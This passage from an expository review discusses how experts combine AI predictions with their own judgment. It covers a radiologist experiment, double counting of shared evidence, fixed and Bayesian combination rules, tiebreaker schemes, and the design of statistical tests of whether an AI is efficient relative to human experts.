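Correlation neglect can also move her in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI detects the shadow and also a faint texture that is half as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. It multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 4 for the shadow and by ½ for the texture, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The AI has used everything she saw and something she missed, so she should lower her estimate from 50% to 33%. But odds of 1 to 2 are twice the odds for a random patient, so if she treats the prediction as independent evidence of pneumonia, she will double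 her own odds and raise her estimate to 67%.

### An experiment with radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well professionals combine an AI's predictions with their own information. They first circulated the study in 2023, and the results here come from the August 2026 version. The 227 participants were practising radiologists, most recruited through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. They diagnosed patients drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford.

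Participants always saw the chest X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so the clinical history was contextual information that the AI lacked.

In the experiment, 159 of the radiologists worked in all four conditions but never saw the same patient twice. The other 68 judged the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each person's estimate changed. Thirty-three of them judged every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 judged each patient first without the AI and then with it.

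Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient from the X-ray and the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this study means agreement with this standard.

The main results cover two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. With the X-ray alone, a radiologist's reported probability differed from the specialists' answer (0% or 100%) by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.4. The AI's predictions had no clear effect, increasing the error by 0.3 points with the same standard error. Giving radiologists both the history and the predictions had no clear effect beyond their separate effects.

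The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not bring their estimates closer to the right answer.

On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was intermediate. Someone who used the predictions perfectly would not lose accuracy, on average, in either situation.

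Some of these results depend on the standard. When the researchers replaced the specialists' answers with the average judgment of the other participants, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. The benefit of clinical history was too small to distinguish from zero in cases where the specialists' verdict was clear, and it disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-rays. The specialists had read the clinical history themselves, so giving it to participants may have helped them agree with the specialists without always making them more accurate.

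### What the radiologists could have added

The radiologists' unaided estimates are more direct evidence of whether they had information that the AI lacked. Among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists who had not seen those predictions gave higher probabilities to the patients whom the specialists judged to have the condition than to the others.

The researchers also fitted a simple rule that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's prediction. They measured accuracy by the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the combination 0.88, which put it above 86% of radiologists. Since this measure depends only on how patients rank, recalibrating the AI's predictions for a single condition could not have raised the AI's score.

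The gain was measured across two conditions pooled together, though, and part of it might have come from recalibrating the AI separately for each. When the researchers analysed the conditions one at a time, the combination still beat the AI, but by less. Performance rose from the 69th percentile of radiologists with the AI alone to the 71st with the combination for cloudy areas in the lungs, and from the 69th to the 73rd for the heart and central chest.

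In the 73% of cases where the specialists' verdict was clear, the combination was at the 62nd percentile and the AI at the 61st. Most of what the radiologists could add therefore seems to concern borderline cases, where the specialists may share the radiologists' habits, as in the study of collapsed lungs. The results are decent evidence that the AI was not efficient relative to these radiologists, but the information it lacked may not have been very useful.

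### How they combined the two

Using the 68 radiologists who saw the same patients with and without the AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a model of how people update. In terms of odds, it is

odds with the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (her own odds)^d

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. If the radiologist combined the prediction with their own information perfectly, b and d would both be 1, and the strength would reflect only what the prediction adds to that information.

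The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Evidence from the AI that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4, an example of automation neglect. The radiologists also seem to have ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The model fitted much better when it calculated the strength of the AI's evidence as if it were independent of theirs. It then correctly predicted that AI estimates between 20% and 60% would raise the radiologists' estimates on average, although combining the evidence perfectly would have lowered them.

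Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, so they can't simply have been reporting whichever probability was higher, their own or the AI's. The researchers had considered that rule as one way radiologists might behave if they were reluctant to rule anything out, perhaps for fear of liability.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. After the researchers corrected each radiologist's unaided estimates for miscalibration, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence almost as much weight as their own, but the version that ignored overlap still fitted best. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

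To estimate how much these mistakes reduced accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the effect double counting should have on each. The table shows how the AI's predictions changed the average error, in percentage points, and how they would have changed it if the radiologists had combined all the evidence correctly.

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with correct updating |
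|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Moves the estimate the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves the estimate the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighting the rows by their shares gives an observed change close to zero. Correct updating would have reduced the error by about 7.7 points, or roughly a third. Some of that gain would not have required the AI, because correct updating would also have fixed the radiologists' tendency to overestimate. Their average estimate was 23%, while the specialists found the conditions in about 15% of cases.

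The observed changes match the pattern that double counting predicts, but they may exaggerate its effects. A radiologist's reading of the same X-ray varies from one occasion to the next, and the sorting depends partly on her unaided reading, so an unusually good first reading will tend to precede a worse one even if the AI has no influence. The fitted model, which leaves out this noise, predicts smaller changes in the same directions, such as a loss of 2.3 points instead of 4.2 in the last row.

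### Worse than unaided, or worse than the AI

Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting an AI can't by itself make people's decisions worse than they would be unaided. Suppose a radiologist recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above 50%. Her own estimate is 40%, and the new information in the AI's prediction should raise it to 70%. If she underweights that information, she might reach 55% and correctly change her mind, or reach only 45% and make the same mistake she would have made alone. She can't change her mind wrongly, because if part of the evidence is enough to take her past 50%, all of it would be too.

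The proof assumes that the expert weighs her own evidence correctly and counts only what is new in the AI's prediction. If she ignores the overlap, the AI's prediction will in some cases lead her to a worse decision, however little weight she gives it. In the example with the faint texture, a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise her probability from 50% to about 54%, when she should lower it to 33%.

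Underweighting the AI reduces the error in that example, since a radiologist who gave it full weight would have gone to 67%. When the AI saw only the shadow, the estimated weights would give 59% instead of 80%, and the right answer was 50%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their decisions worse, unless they also learned to discount the evidence they had already used.

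People who underweight an AI can still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the expert who values houses has a standard error of $20,000, her AI has a standard error of $10,000, and their errors are uncorrelated. If she gives the AI's valuation a weight of only 10%, her standard error falls to about $18,000. A study that compared her with her unaided self would find that the AI had helped, while an override study, which would compare her with the AI, would find that her changes had nearly doubled its error.

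Underweighting alone could therefore produce the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024. When the AI was better than people working alone, people using it did better than they did alone but did not beat the AI. Underweighting is unlikely to be the whole explanation when people do worse with an AI than without it, as the radiologists did when the AI was uncertain.

### How overlap changes the best policy

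Amin and colleagues model how improvements in AI systems affect someone who double counts evidence. By the earlier identity, that person's gain over working alone is the marginal value of the AI's signal minus what they call a behavioural penalty, the loss from misusing the signal.

In their model, there is a large pool of independent clues about some quantity. The person and the AI each see some of the clues and average them to form an estimate. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how accurate each estimate is but treats the two as independent, so she counts the shared clues twice.

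The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its error variance, so it grows in proportion to the number of clues. Call the person's precision τH, the AI's τA, and the precision of what everyone knows in advance τ0. If T is the sum of all three, the mean squared error of the person using the AI is

1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the error she would have if the two estimates were independent, and the second is the additional error caused by the overlap.

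Suppose the person has 50 clues, prior knowledge is equivalent to another 50, and she has 60% of the AI's clues. The table shows the mean squared error of each way of deciding, scaled so that the person deciding alone scores 100.

| AI's clues | Clues only the person has | AI alone | Person using the AI | Best combination of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 166.7 | 100.8 | 98.3 |
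| 40 | 26 | 111.1 | 95.9 | 91.8 |
| 70 | 8 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 81.6 |

When the AI has only 10 clues, the person does slightly worse with it than alone. When it has 40, the person using the AI does better than either would alone, which is complementarity. When it has 70, she still does better with the AI than alone, but the AI alone does best.

Amin and colleagues show that the sequence depends on the overlap:

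- **Low overlap (λ below 50%)**: even a weak AI helps, because most of its clues are new to the person. The person using the AI does best at first, and the AI alone does best once it is good enough.
- **Intermediate overlap (50% to 75% in this example)**: a weak AI does harm, so the person should begin by working alone. As the AI improves, it becomes best for her to use it, and later to leave the decision to the AI.
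- **High overlap (above 75% in this example)**: the person using the AI is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes more accurate than she is, and the AI should decide alone after that.

The upper boundary varies between 50% and 100%, depending on how much the person's own clues are worth compared with prior knowledge, so it isn't always 75%.

Amin and colleagues assume in these sequences that overlap stays the same as AI improves. They justify this by supposing that better systems draw more clues at random from the same pool, and so pick up familiar and unfamiliar clues in the same proportion. They acknowledge that overlap would change if an AI gained access to new kinds of data or if people attended to different things. They also suggest changing it deliberately, by training AI systems to predict what people miss. They have not measured overlap in any real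 setting, so the model can't yet predict which sequence will occur in radiology or any other field.

They conclude that full automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. This requires enough clues to be available to the AI. In the example, the AI alone overtakes the person using it once it has about 60 clues. If it could only ever get 55, because no one records the rest, such as a patient's manner, it would never reach that point.

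The model also leaves out underweighting. Suppose the person in the example double counts, but counts each of the AI's clues as only a quarter of a clue. Her errors would be 98.6, 94.6 and 90.8. She would do better than before with the two weaker AIs, because she would double count less, but worse with the strongest, because she would waste more of its information.

### Automating while the person still knows something

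When the AI in the example has 70 clues, an override study would find that the person's changes raised the error from 83.3 to 87.9. If the only options were the person, the AI, or the person using the AI, the AI alone would be the best choice. But she still has eight clues that the AI lacks, and the best combination of their estimates would lower the error to 81.6, so the AI is not efficient relative to her.

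This is true in the model for any overlap between 0% and 100%, provided the pool of clues is large enough. As the AI improves, it always reaches a stage at which it does best alone even though the person still has clues it lacks. Automation is the best option at that stage because of the way she combines the evidence. If she stopped double counting, she would do better using the AI than working alone or leaving the decision to it, at least if we ignore the time she spends.

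Her estimate also conveys her knowledge poorly, because it mixes her eight useful clues with 42 that the AI already has. If she could pass on the eight clues themselves, the error would fall further, to 78.1. A doctor does this by telling a colleague "the patient takes blood thinners" instead of only "I'd put the risk at 40%."

The radiology experiment led to a similar conclusion about policy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should diagnose cloudy areas in the lungs, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a missed diagnosis and the cost of a radiologist's time. When a missed diagnosis was costly enough, the best policy was to assign 51% of the cases to radiologists, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction, and the rest to the AI. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, they would have used the AI in many more cases under the best policy.

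## Combining the two judgments by a fixed rule

People can underweight an AI's predictions or double count shared evidence when they combine the AI's judgment with their own. An organisation can instead collect the two judgments separately and combine them with the same formula in every case. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tried this in five business forecasting situations. In all five, combining the managers' forecasts with those of a simple statistical model predicted outcomes better than either did alone. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher for the combination than for the better of the two.

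They also assessed the simplest formula, which gives the manager and the model half the weight each. An equal split works only if the two are about equally accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the more accurate forecaster as long as the other's standard error is less than about 1.7 times as large. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. A manager working with a simple model in 1990 could plausibly have been within those limits, but an expert working with a much more accurate AI would need a smaller weight.

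A fixed rule for combining the two judgments can use information that is lost when the expert decides for herself when to override the AI, because she no longer has to know how much weight her judgment deserves. A statistician estimates that weight from past cases, and it stays the same when the expert is tired or annoyed with the AI. If the combination is more accurate than the AI alone, the AI isn't efficient relative to her, even if her own overrides failed.

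But the rule also dilutes the expert's judgment when she has a very good reason for it. Suppose the AI values a house at $300,000 and the expert, who knows it burned down yesterday, values it at $50,000. If the rule gives her estimate a weight of 0.2, the combined valuation is $250,000.

### Recording the human judgment first

The expert has to commit to her judgment before she sees the AI's. Suppose the AI values a house at $300,000, and the expert reports $310,000 after seeing that figure. She might have started at $320,000 and moved halfway to the AI's figure, or started at $350,000 and moved 80% of the way. With a weight of 0.2 on her original estimate, the combined valuation should be $304,000 in the first case and $310,000 in the second, but we can't tell from her report which case we are in.

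If an expert always moved her estimate toward the AI's by the same percentage, a statistician could work backwards to her original estimate. When the percentage varies from case to case, some of the information in that estimate is lost. The loss is worse with yes-or-no answers, because an expert who switches to the AI's answer leaves no trace of her own. Her errors also become more like the AI's, which makes her less useful as a second opinion.

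Asking people for a judgment first can change how they use the AI, as the reanalysis of the rearrest experiment suggested. This matters less with a fixed rule, since the expert never needs to see the AI's answer.

### A Bayesian combination

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used a more sophisticated rule to combine separate judgments. They asked 145 people to classify distorted images into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 images and gave a probability for every category.

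The rule assumes that each classifier, human or machine, has a hidden score for every category. The correct category gets a higher score on average, but random noise sometimes gives a wrong category the highest score. Using images with known answers, the researchers estimated how noisy each classifier's scores were and how strongly the noise was correlated between classifiers. The rule then uses Bayes' theorem to find the most likely category for a new image from the person's answer and confidence and the machine's probabilities.

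Let dH and dM stand for how far the correct category's average score is above the others for the human and the machine, measured in units of noise. In the simplified version that Steyvers and colleagues analyse, the equivalent figure for the pair is d, where

d² = (dH² + dM² − 2ρ·dH·dM) / (1 − ρ²)

and ρ is the correlation between the human's and the machine's scores. A higher d means higher accuracy. More correlation lowers the pair's accuracy as long as ρ is below the ratio of the smaller d to the larger one. When ρ equals that ratio, the pair is exactly as accurate as its better member, so the other adds nothing. The expert who values houses was in the same position when the correlation between her errors and the AI's was sA/sH.

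Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. At a correlation of 0.4, a machine with a d of 2 and a person with a d of 1.5 would have a combined d of 2.14. If the person's d were 1, the combined d would be only 2.01.

Their test for complementarity is whether a human–machine pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. In the model, a second machine can only help, so passing this test is harder than beating one machine. Two machines that each have a d of 2, with a correlation of 0.7, would reach a combined d of 2.17. A pair made up of one of these machines and the person with a d of 1.5 would therefore fail the test, even though it would be more accurate than the machine alone.

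In the experiment, human–machine pairs usually passed only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Some pairs passed even though both machines in the comparison were more accurate than the person, which is good evidence that those machines weren't efficient relative to people. The networks are old, and artificial distortion may affect machines differently from people, so we can't infer much about current systems from this result.

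On the most distorted images, the rule was right 63.6% of the time when it used only both parties' answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used their confidence and corrected for each one's typical mistakes. Organisations that record only an expert's final answer are therefore probably discarding some of what she knows.

### A second person as tiebreaker

The Bayesian rule needs past cases with known answers, but *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that doesn't. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also judging without the AI's help, breaks the tie.

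The researchers applied this rule to 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided, and compared the rule's results for these pairs with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The difference comes from how people resolved disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people with advice adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, people with advice rejected the AI's answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected it only 47% of the time.

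Tiebreakers did better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13. At the rates above, people with advice would get about 18 of these 34 cases right, and tiebreakers would get about 21.

Some of that gain comes from using more people. The rule required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it did worse than advice when that person was among the least accurate.

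### Comparing the rule with the AI alone

Following the AI in all 34 disagreements would also have produced about 21 right answers. Averaged over the 10 datasets, the tiebreaker rule therefore seems to have been about as accurate as the AI alone, which was right in 77% of cases and is much harder to outperform than people who have its advice.

The next table gives the AI's accuracy in each dataset and the number of percentage points by which the rule beat people with advice.

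| Task | AI alone | Rule's gain over people with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | 83% | 4.7 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 |
| Skin cancer (109 dermatologists) | 80% | 3.3 |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 |
| Colonoscopy (experts) | 79% | 2.2 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 |
| Colonoscopy (non-experts) | 79% | 1.1 |
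| Sentiment of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 |

The rule can be much more accurate than people with advice and still be much less accurate than the AI alone. Its gain over people with advice was largest for hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent, the rule would be right about 70% of the time on that task, far below the AI's 87%. There, people who knew how accurate the AI was beat the rule by 6 points.

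At the other extreme, people judging book reviews were right 88% of the time, so the same calculation puts the rule's accuracy at about 95%, compared with 84% for the AI. The true figure is probably lower, because errors are rarely independent. The rule probably also beat the AI in the colonoscopy study. Campagner and colleagues, who scored that study somewhat differently, found that endoscopists with advice were right 80% of the time and the AI 73%, and the rule did better than the endoscopists with advice. For headlines, the AI was easy to beat because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Berger and colleagues report that, in general, the rule narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI and widened their lead where they did better.

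In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues applied the rule to two datasets on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfakes and one on rearrest. The rule beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but the AI alone beat the rule on all six datasets, even the one on rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people.

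The rule changes the AI's answer only when two people independently oppose it. This improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of those cases, which would be quite easy to achieve if people's errors were independent. Two people who are each right 75% of the time would then be worth following over any AI with an accuracy below 90%. But people tend to make the same mistakes, and in five of the six datasets their answers were more correlated with each other's than with the AI's.

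The combined figures for the 10 datasets suggest how much information was in the disagreements:

| What people answered | AI wrong |
|---|---|
| First person agreed with the AI | 15% |
| First person disagreed, tiebreaker sided with the AI | 32% |
| Both people disagreed with the AI | 50% |

These percentages are rough because they average over very different tasks, and the AI's own confidence may already have reflected some of the pattern. But an AI that is wrong 23% of the time overall and 50% of the time when two people oppose it is probably not efficient relative to those two people. Reversing its answer in such cases gains nothing, because the answer is right half the time, but these would be sensible cases for a further test.

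### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

The tiebreaker rule gives the AI one vote, just like each person, because nobody has measured how much more its vote deserves. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that using probabilities doesn't solve this problem, even when a doctor and an AI are both calibrated and so have already indicated how reliable they are in each case.

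The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. A rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party. The theorem says that every reliable rule follows the same party in essentially every case, unless another party is certain. Any other rule, such as averaging the probabilities or trusting whoever is more confident, will be less accurate than the least accurate party in some situations.

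To see why, imagine two hospitals with 100 patients each:

| AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | North Hospital | South Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | no patients | 10 patients, 10 ill |
| 60% | 20% | 25 patients, 15 ill | 15 patients, 5 ill |
| 20% | 60% | 25 patients, 15 ill | 15 patients, 5 ill |
| 20% | 20% | 50 patients, none ill | 60 patients, 10 ill |

At both hospitals, the AI assigns a 60% risk of illness to 25 patients, of whom 15 are ill, and a 20% risk to 75 patients, of whom 15 are ill. The same is true of the doctor. Both are perfectly calibrated, and working alone, each would diagnose 75 of the 100 patients correctly. Someone who checked the AI and the doctor separately could not tell the two hospitals apart.

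When the doctor and the AI disagree, 60% of the patients are ill at North but only 33% at South. The average of the doctor's and the AI's probabilities is 40% in these cases, so a rule based on the average would call all of these patients healthy. That rule would get 80 diagnoses right at South but only 70 at North, whereas always following the doctor, or always following the AI, gets 75 right at both. Calling all of these patients ill would get 80 right at North and 70 at South.

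The doctor's calibration doesn't help because it describes all the patients to whom she gives a certain probability, and it doesn't carry over to the ones about whom the AI disagrees. At North, 20% of the patients she puts at 20% are ill, but of those patients, 60% of the ones the AI puts at 60% are ill.

Certainty is the exception, because if a calibrated doctor gives some patients a 100% risk, all of them are ill and the AI's opinion about them can't matter. Even 95% isn't enough. If she gives 100 patients a 95% risk, five are healthy, and those five might be exactly the ones she and the AI disagree about. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors. This would suit the expert who knows that the house has burned down, but only if she is right every time she claims to be certain.

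The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often a sensible rule will fail. It also applies to the number of right answers, and other measures can behave differently. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites a classical result that the squared error of an average equals the forecasters' average squared error minus a non-negative term for how much their forecasts differ. An average therefore can't have a larger squared error than the worst forecaster. At North, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.16 but reduces the number of correct diagnoses from 75 to 70.

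### Failed overrides without any bias

Suppose the doctor at North sees the AI's estimates and overrides it whenever she is more confident than it is. She overrides it for the 25 patients whom it puts at 60% and she puts at 20%. This corrects 10 errors but introduces 15, so accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. An override study would report that her judgment added nothing. But the best combination of her judgments and the AI's would reach 80%, so the AI isn't efficient relative to her.

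She hasn't shown algorithm aversion or automation bias, and she knows exactly how reliable she and the AI each are. At South, the same policy would have raised accuracy to 80%. She fails at North because nobody has told her what usually happens to patients when she and the AI disagree about them. Neither her track record nor the AI's contains that information, because it requires a record of both judgments and the outcome for the same patients.

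Peng and colleagues note that people who see an AI's probability before deciding are usually in this position, so the overrides in some studies may have failed for the same reason. It is hard to tell how many studies this affected, because the people in them also often made the errors described earlier.

### Learning to defer

According to Peng and colleagues, successful methods for combining predictions rely on independent errors or on data about how the judgments and the outcome are related. No one can guarantee that a person's errors will be independent of an AI's, so Peng and colleagues recommend collecting the data. One way to use it is learning to defer, in which developers train a system on past cases that include both a person's answers and the outcomes. The system learns to answer some cases itself and pass the rest to the person.

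At North, joint records would show that when the AI gives a 20% risk, the doctor is right 87% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. When it gives a 60% risk, the AI is right more often than she is. The system should therefore pass the 20% cases to her and decide the others itself, which gets 80 diagnoses right. At South, it should decide the 20% cases itself and pass the others to the doctor, which also gets 80 right.

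Deferral reaches the best possible accuracy in this example, but it won't always. Campagner and colleagues point out that only one party produces each final answer, so the system can waste evidence when both have something to contribute. They also cite a proof that finding the best way to defer is computationally infeasible in general. The records also go out of date when the hospital updates the AI or hires a new doctor.

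### Adding human forecasts to AI forecasts

Forecasting is a good place to test fixed rules because people and AI systems can answer the same questions separately, and the correct answers eventually become known. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that independent errors can matter more than accuracy, so people could plausibly improve a combined forecast even if they are less accurate than the AI system. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes research showing that leading language models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a person might improve a model's forecast more than another model would.

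So far, people have struggled to add anything to the best AI's judgments when a crude rule combines the two. In Berger and colleagues' two forecasting datasets, the tiebreaker rule beat a majority vote of three people by 10.4 and 4.5 points but did worse than the AI alone. The participants came from online platforms and social media, so they may not have been skilled forecasters.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and 20 language models forecast how new ventures would do. The combined forecasts of the best person and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than Gemini's alone. Larger groups, including one with every person and every model, also did worse than Gemini. But the combinations used standard methods such as adding up rankings, which can give a weak forecaster too much influence. The researchers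 identified the best model from the results, so some of its lead may have been luck.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a better test of the AI forecasting system it describes. It compares the system's forecasts with market prices, which pool the judgments of many traders, and estimates the best weights for combining the two from the data. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. To avoid overstating the combination's accuracy, the paper scores it on each question using weights estimated from the other questions.

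On one of two benchmarks, the rule gave the AI most of the weight, and adding the market price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse. The AI may have been efficient relative to the market there, although a rule that excludes negative weights could have missed information in the price. On the other benchmark, the rule gave the AI only about a third of the weight, and the combination beat both the AI and the market, so each had information that the other lacked.

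Market prices aren't purely human forecasts, since some traders use AI. The models in these comparisons are also well behind the best available in late 2026. One of Berger and colleagues' datasets used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. A market that improved on the AI forecasts of 2025 may add less to today's, and measuring how much it adds would require a new comparison with newly estimated weights.

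## What evidence would support a claim of efficiency

Failed overrides are weak evidence of efficiency because they have many other possible causes. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers could rule those causes out. For example, hundreds of skilled radiologists might work with the same AI for a year, learning the correct diagnosis in every case, and still fail to beat it even though the hospital pays them for each error they catch. Statisticians might also collect judgments that the radiologists made without the AI, fit every combination rule they can think of, and find that none beats the AI on new patients.

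It would then be hard to argue that the radiologists had useful knowledge but used it badly, because a fitted rule doesn't depend on how well they use what they know. Suppose there is again a 50% chance that the experts can predict the AI's errors. If a study would detect that ability 80% of the time and has a 5% false alarm rate, finding nothing raises the probability of efficiency to about 83%. In the override study, which knowledgeable experts would fail 80% of the time, a failure raised it only to 56%. Repeating the better study would raise the probability further, but not by much if every version had the same flaw, such as recording yes-or-no answers when the useful information was in the radiologists' confidence.

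### Paying people to find errors

The case for efficient markets rests partly on a search of this kind. Anyone who finds a predictable error in a price can profit from it, using any method or tool. Traders can also wait for the few occasions when they know something the price doesn't reflect. A doctor in an override study, by contrast, usually has to give an opinion on every case, with little reward for being right and no statistician to help her.

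Few organisations test their own predictions that hard. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that corporations are not epistemically efficient relative to humans, even though the stock prices of large corporations are efficient. It allows a possible exception for the very few that run internal prediction markets with enough participation and subsidy. A subsidy is money the organisation puts into the market so that well-informed traders have something to win.

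An AI developer could do something similar by offering prizes to anyone who identifies a group of cases in which its model's predictions are reliably too high or too low. This would have one advantage over a market, because exploiting a flaw in the model doesn't correct it, so people could collect hundreds of examples to prove that the flaw is real. If a large, well-known prize went unclaimed for years, that would be good evidence that the model is efficient relative to the people who tried to win it.

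### Designing a test

Without such a prize, researchers have to run the search themselves. They should start by recording each expert's judgment, as a probability, before she sees the AI's. They should pay her by a rule that rewards honesty, such as the Brier score. If she thinks a patient has a 70% chance of disease, she expects the best score from reporting 70%.

Average absolute error doesn't reward honesty. If a doctor believes a patient has a 70% chance of being ill and reports a probability of p, her expected error is 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p = 1. To minimise her error, she would report 100% for every patient she considers more likely than not to be ill, and the researchers couldn't tell which of those diagnoses she was more confident about. Guo and colleagues preferred the Brier score for this reason when they reanalysed the deepfake experiment.

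The researchers should also state the loss in advance, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the result they want. But a claim of efficiency covers every loss. Guo and colleagues describe a way to check them all using a set of simple losses, each of which corresponds to a yes-or-no decision with a threshold, such as treating a patient if the risk is above 10%. Any other loss that rewards honest probabilities is equivalent to a mixture of these. If an expert's judgment adds nothing to the AI's prediction at any threshold, it adds nothing under any loss.

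Next, the researchers fit a combination rule on some cases and score it on others. If they used the same cases for both, the rule would look better than it is. For example, adding 20 useless inputs to a linear regression on 200 cases appears to remove about 10% of the error variance but makes predictions on new cases worse. Alur and colleagues suggest comparing how well two models predict new cases, one with the expert's prediction as an additional input and one without it.

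A test of efficiency should compare a model that uses only the AI's prediction with one that also uses the expert's judgment. The first model will correct any miscalibration in the AI's prediction, so the expert won't get credit for a gain that recalibration alone could achieve. The researchers should report the gain from recalibration separately, because a miscalibrated AI isn't efficient either. The second model needs a more flexible way to combine the prediction and the judgment than a fixed weight, which can miss useful judgments.

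The number of cases can determine the result. Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest, which checks whether physicians can tell apart patients with identical inputs, on different numbers of pairs. With 250 pairs, the p-value was 0.003, meaning that physicians with no extra information would do this well by luck about three times in 1,000. With 100 pairs, it was 0.061, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A researcher who tested only 100 pairs might have reported that the physicians added nothing.

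The example of the expert who disputed 30 of the AI's 100 diagnoses shows roughly how many cases a test needs. Her doubts could improve the Brier score by about 0.017. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 370 new patients, beyond those used to fit the rule. If her doubts were half as informative, with the AI right in 70% of the cases she disputed instead of 60%, the gain would be about 0.004 and researchers would need about 1,400 new patients.

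A study can show that the gain from an expert's input is probably below some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to decide on the smallest gain worth having before the study begins. A hospital could compare that limit with the cost of the expert's time.

Researchers should report results separately for each expert and each type of case. Suppose one expert in ten has useful information, all ten disagree with the AI by similar amounts, and the rule gives them all the same weight. The best common weight is then a tenth of the best weight for the informed expert, and the average gain across all cases is a hundredth of the average gain available on her cases. Giving each expert a separate weight would raise that fraction to a tenth.

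Estimating a separate weight for each expert requires more cases per expert and gives chance more influence on the results. If researchers test 60 experts who know nothing useful, about three will pass at the 5% significance level by luck. The researchers can check whether the experts who passed still add information in later cases, much as the bail study compared each judge's earlier and later decisions.

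### Agent-complementary information value

Guo and colleagues turn the core of this test into a single measure, the agent-complementary information value, or ACIV. It is the most that new information V could add for someone who already makes the best use of an agent's decisions D:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D)

Here R is the highest expected payoff an ideal user could get from the information in brackets. If D is the AI's prediction and V is the human judgment, the ACIV is the added value of the human judgment, v(H,A) − v(A). V could also be a laboratory result or a written report, and D could be a person's decisions, so the measure can also identify information that people have missed.

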